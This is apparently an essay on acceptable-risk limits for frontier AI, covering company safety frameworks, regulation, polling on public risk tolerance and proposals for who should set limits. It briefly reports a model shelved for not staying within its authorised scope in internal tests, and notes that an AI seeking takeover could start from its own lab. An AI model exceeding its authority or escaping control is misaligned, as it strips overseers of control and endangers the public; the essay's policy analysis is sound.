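*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI produced both this assessment and the framework by Campos and colleagues that supplied its criteria, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own proposal. They also measure what companies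 have written rather than what they do. Campos and colleagues had already found that no developer explicitly stated a risk tolerance of the kind they recommend.

The frameworks are also vague about who decides. Many companies say they "may consider" pausing development but don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Some companies could probably improve easily, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

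OpenAI's framework defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind's defines "critical capability levels". Neither set of levels is a limit on the probability of extinction or loss of control.

Anthropic's approach has changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on a published roadmap, risk reports and external review. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite takes significant responsibility for moving away from what many readers had understood as a promise to pause unilaterally.

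Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report. According to Anthropic, the trust can also approve the choice of reviewers. That makes it less likely that the panel will be biased in the company's favor. Outside reviewers can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, but they need a stated limit to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and ratings such as "low" and "very low" don't set one.

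### What governments have adopted

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations as a first test for identifying them. Koessler and colleagues consider such compute thresholds a very poor measure of risk, but a useful initial filter because developers can measure computing power early.

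A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories commit to setting their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, and to using them to judge each model and decide whether to develop, release or use it. The commitment contains no figure, so its wording would allow one signatory to accept a 1% risk of losing control of an AI and another to refuse anything above one in a million.

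The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. A regulator who disputed a company's estimate would therefore have no standard method to point to.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This may discourage companies from stating a number, because a court might recognise that a company had broken a promise to keep the risk below 0.1%, while a promise to keep it "appropriate" is very hard to break. The law would work better with a minimum standard that companies couldn't write themselves.

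In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not include a numerical limit on the risk of extinction or loss of control. An auditor could still check whether a company had followed its own procedures, which would be an improvement where no outsider checks them now.

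Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems caused by scientific disagreement from problems caused by organisations not implementing what people already agree on. The lack of limits on acceptable risk is mostly the second kind of problem, because we need to understand AI much better to estimate the risk of extinction, but not to say how much risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

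OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did not publish a probability that the model would cause a catastrophe.

The decision shows that a developer can refuse to release a system without settling how dangerous it is. Assessors who put the extinction risk at 0.1%, 5% and 60% might all agree that a model is not ready if it exceeds its authority. A rule about behaviour is also easier to test than a limit on extinction risk. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so its refusal is good evidence that test results can change a company's plans.

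OpenAI's refusal to release the model is of limited use as a precedent. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much the model would have to improve. Suppose it exceeded its authority in 2% of tasks and a revised version did so in 1%. OpenAI could reasonably release the revised version or hold it back, since there would be no published standard for either choice to violate. The refusal also doesn't show that the risk from the models OpenAI did release was acceptable.

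A limit on extinction risk has to apply to training and internal use as well as to public release, because an AI that wanted to take over could begin from the laboratory that built it.

Governments have also restricted AI models without referring to a limit on extinction risk. On 12 June 2026, the United States used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that the order came shortly after its survey closed. The median expert and superforecaster in that survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An export control may keep a dangerous tool from foreign users, but it does little about a system that could escape human control, because such a system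 would be just as dangerous if only Americans could use it.

### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should in principle set them, through democratically legitimate processes. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, decides what rate of catastrophic failure is acceptable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies also commonly set acceptable risk levels for nuclear energy, food and medicines.

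The main reason not to let developers set the limit is that their interests differ from everyone else's. A company's owners would receive a large share of the profits from a successful superintelligence, but almost all the people killed by a failed one would be outsiders. Even an honest director could give too much weight to benefits she expects to share. Without regulation, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. People would then at least know how much risk they were being asked to accept.

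Regulators depend on companies for much of their information, and a national regulator has no authority over foreign developers. Only an international agreement could divide a single risk budget among countries. The governments at the Seoul summit said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

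It may help to divide the decision among different bodies, so that no single one controls both the limit and the risk estimate. A legislature could set the limit, since that is a choice about values and elected representatives have the best claim to make it. A regulator could choose and pay the assessors, and the developer could supply the evidence. The developer could still decide by itself not to launch, as OpenAI did, but it would need others' approval to launch.

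### What risk would the public accept?

Most polls on AI ask how dangerous people think it is rather than how much danger they would accept. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median answer among all American adults would be 15% and the mean 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In an earlier survey that offered verbal categories instead of percentages, an estimated 66% considered extinction "not at all likely". Answers this sensitive to the format are a poor basis for estimating the risk, and questions about tolerance could have the same problem.

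A poll for Politico in September 2026 came closer to asking about tolerance. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults, of whom 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state news report on the same poll, adds that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the American lead. These answers show which way people lean but not how much risk they would accept, since the 37% would include both someone who would accept a 0.01% risk to keep the lead and someone who would accept 10%.

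*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 respondents to an Australian survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. 80% would support a ten-year delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

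These respondents are much more cautious than calculations based on life expectancy would suggest. For someone with 40 years left, 20 extra years would justify a risk of death of up to 33%, yet half of the sample refused 1%. The preference for a ten-year delay is also hard to explain if only people now alive count. If catastrophe means extinction and a safe AI would give everyone a vastly longer life, launching at a 5% risk would bring 95% of people now alive to that future on average. Waiting ten years would bring about 92%, because more people would die of other causes during the wait than would be saved by the lower risk. People who prefer to wait may care about future generations or doubt that the benefits would be so large.

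Respondents also seem to want a much stricter limit when the question mentions aeroplanes. In Noetel's survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says kills about 150 people a year. An AI with a yearly extinction risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, close to Russell's limit of one in 100 million, would cause the same number of expected deaths. Over 75 years, the risk would be about 1.4 in a million, roughly 7,000 times less than 1%. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk would accept it, at least 44% of the sample would accept that risk and also expect AI to be as safe as aviation.

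These answers may be consistent, because the 1% question offered large benefits, while the comparison with aviation may have made people think of an ordinary product that ought to be safe. But a government could get very different limits from the same voters by changing the question. People also answered without having to bear the consequences of a delay, and "catastrophe" may include events far smaller than extinction.

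The survey is still useful evidence against some limits. A government would find it very hard to claim public consent for a 10% risk of extinction when half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe that came with large benefits. To find a more exact limit, the government could give a representative group of citizens several weeks to question experts and compare specific risks, benefits and delays. The group should also consider what rivals would do, since someone who rejects a 1% risk when the alternative is safety might accept it if the alternative is a 5% risk.

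Noetel found that only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the United States, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. So the public is fairly clearly opposed to letting companies alone set the acceptable level of risk, even where it has no settled view on what that level should be.

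### Consensus in place of a number

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. It sets no numerical limit on extinction risk.

This puts the burden of proof on developers and gives the public a direct say. It also deals simply with the three assessors who put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 60%. They have no consensus, so the project may not go ahead, and nobody has to choose between two kinds of average. Public support would partly answer the objection that people have not consented to the risk, though a minority would still bear it unwillingly.

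A scientific consensus that a system is safe would still depend on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose every scientist agreed that a superintelligence had a 1% chance of causing extinction. Some would call that safe enough and others would consider it outrageous, so there would still be no consensus that the system was safe. Someone would also have to decide how broad a consensus must be. If 90% of scientists put the risk at one in a million and the other 10% put it at 50%, the simple average would be about 5%, even though most people would call that broad agreement.

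A consensus can also be wrong or form for bad reasons. A faulty argument reassured the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider, and AI researchers who depend on a few companies for jobs and access may be reluctant to disagree with them. The two conditions therefore work better alongside a numerical limit than instead of one. The limit would define what scientists had to agree on, and requiring wide agreement would make it harder for a developer to claim it had met the limit with the support of only a few friendly assessors.
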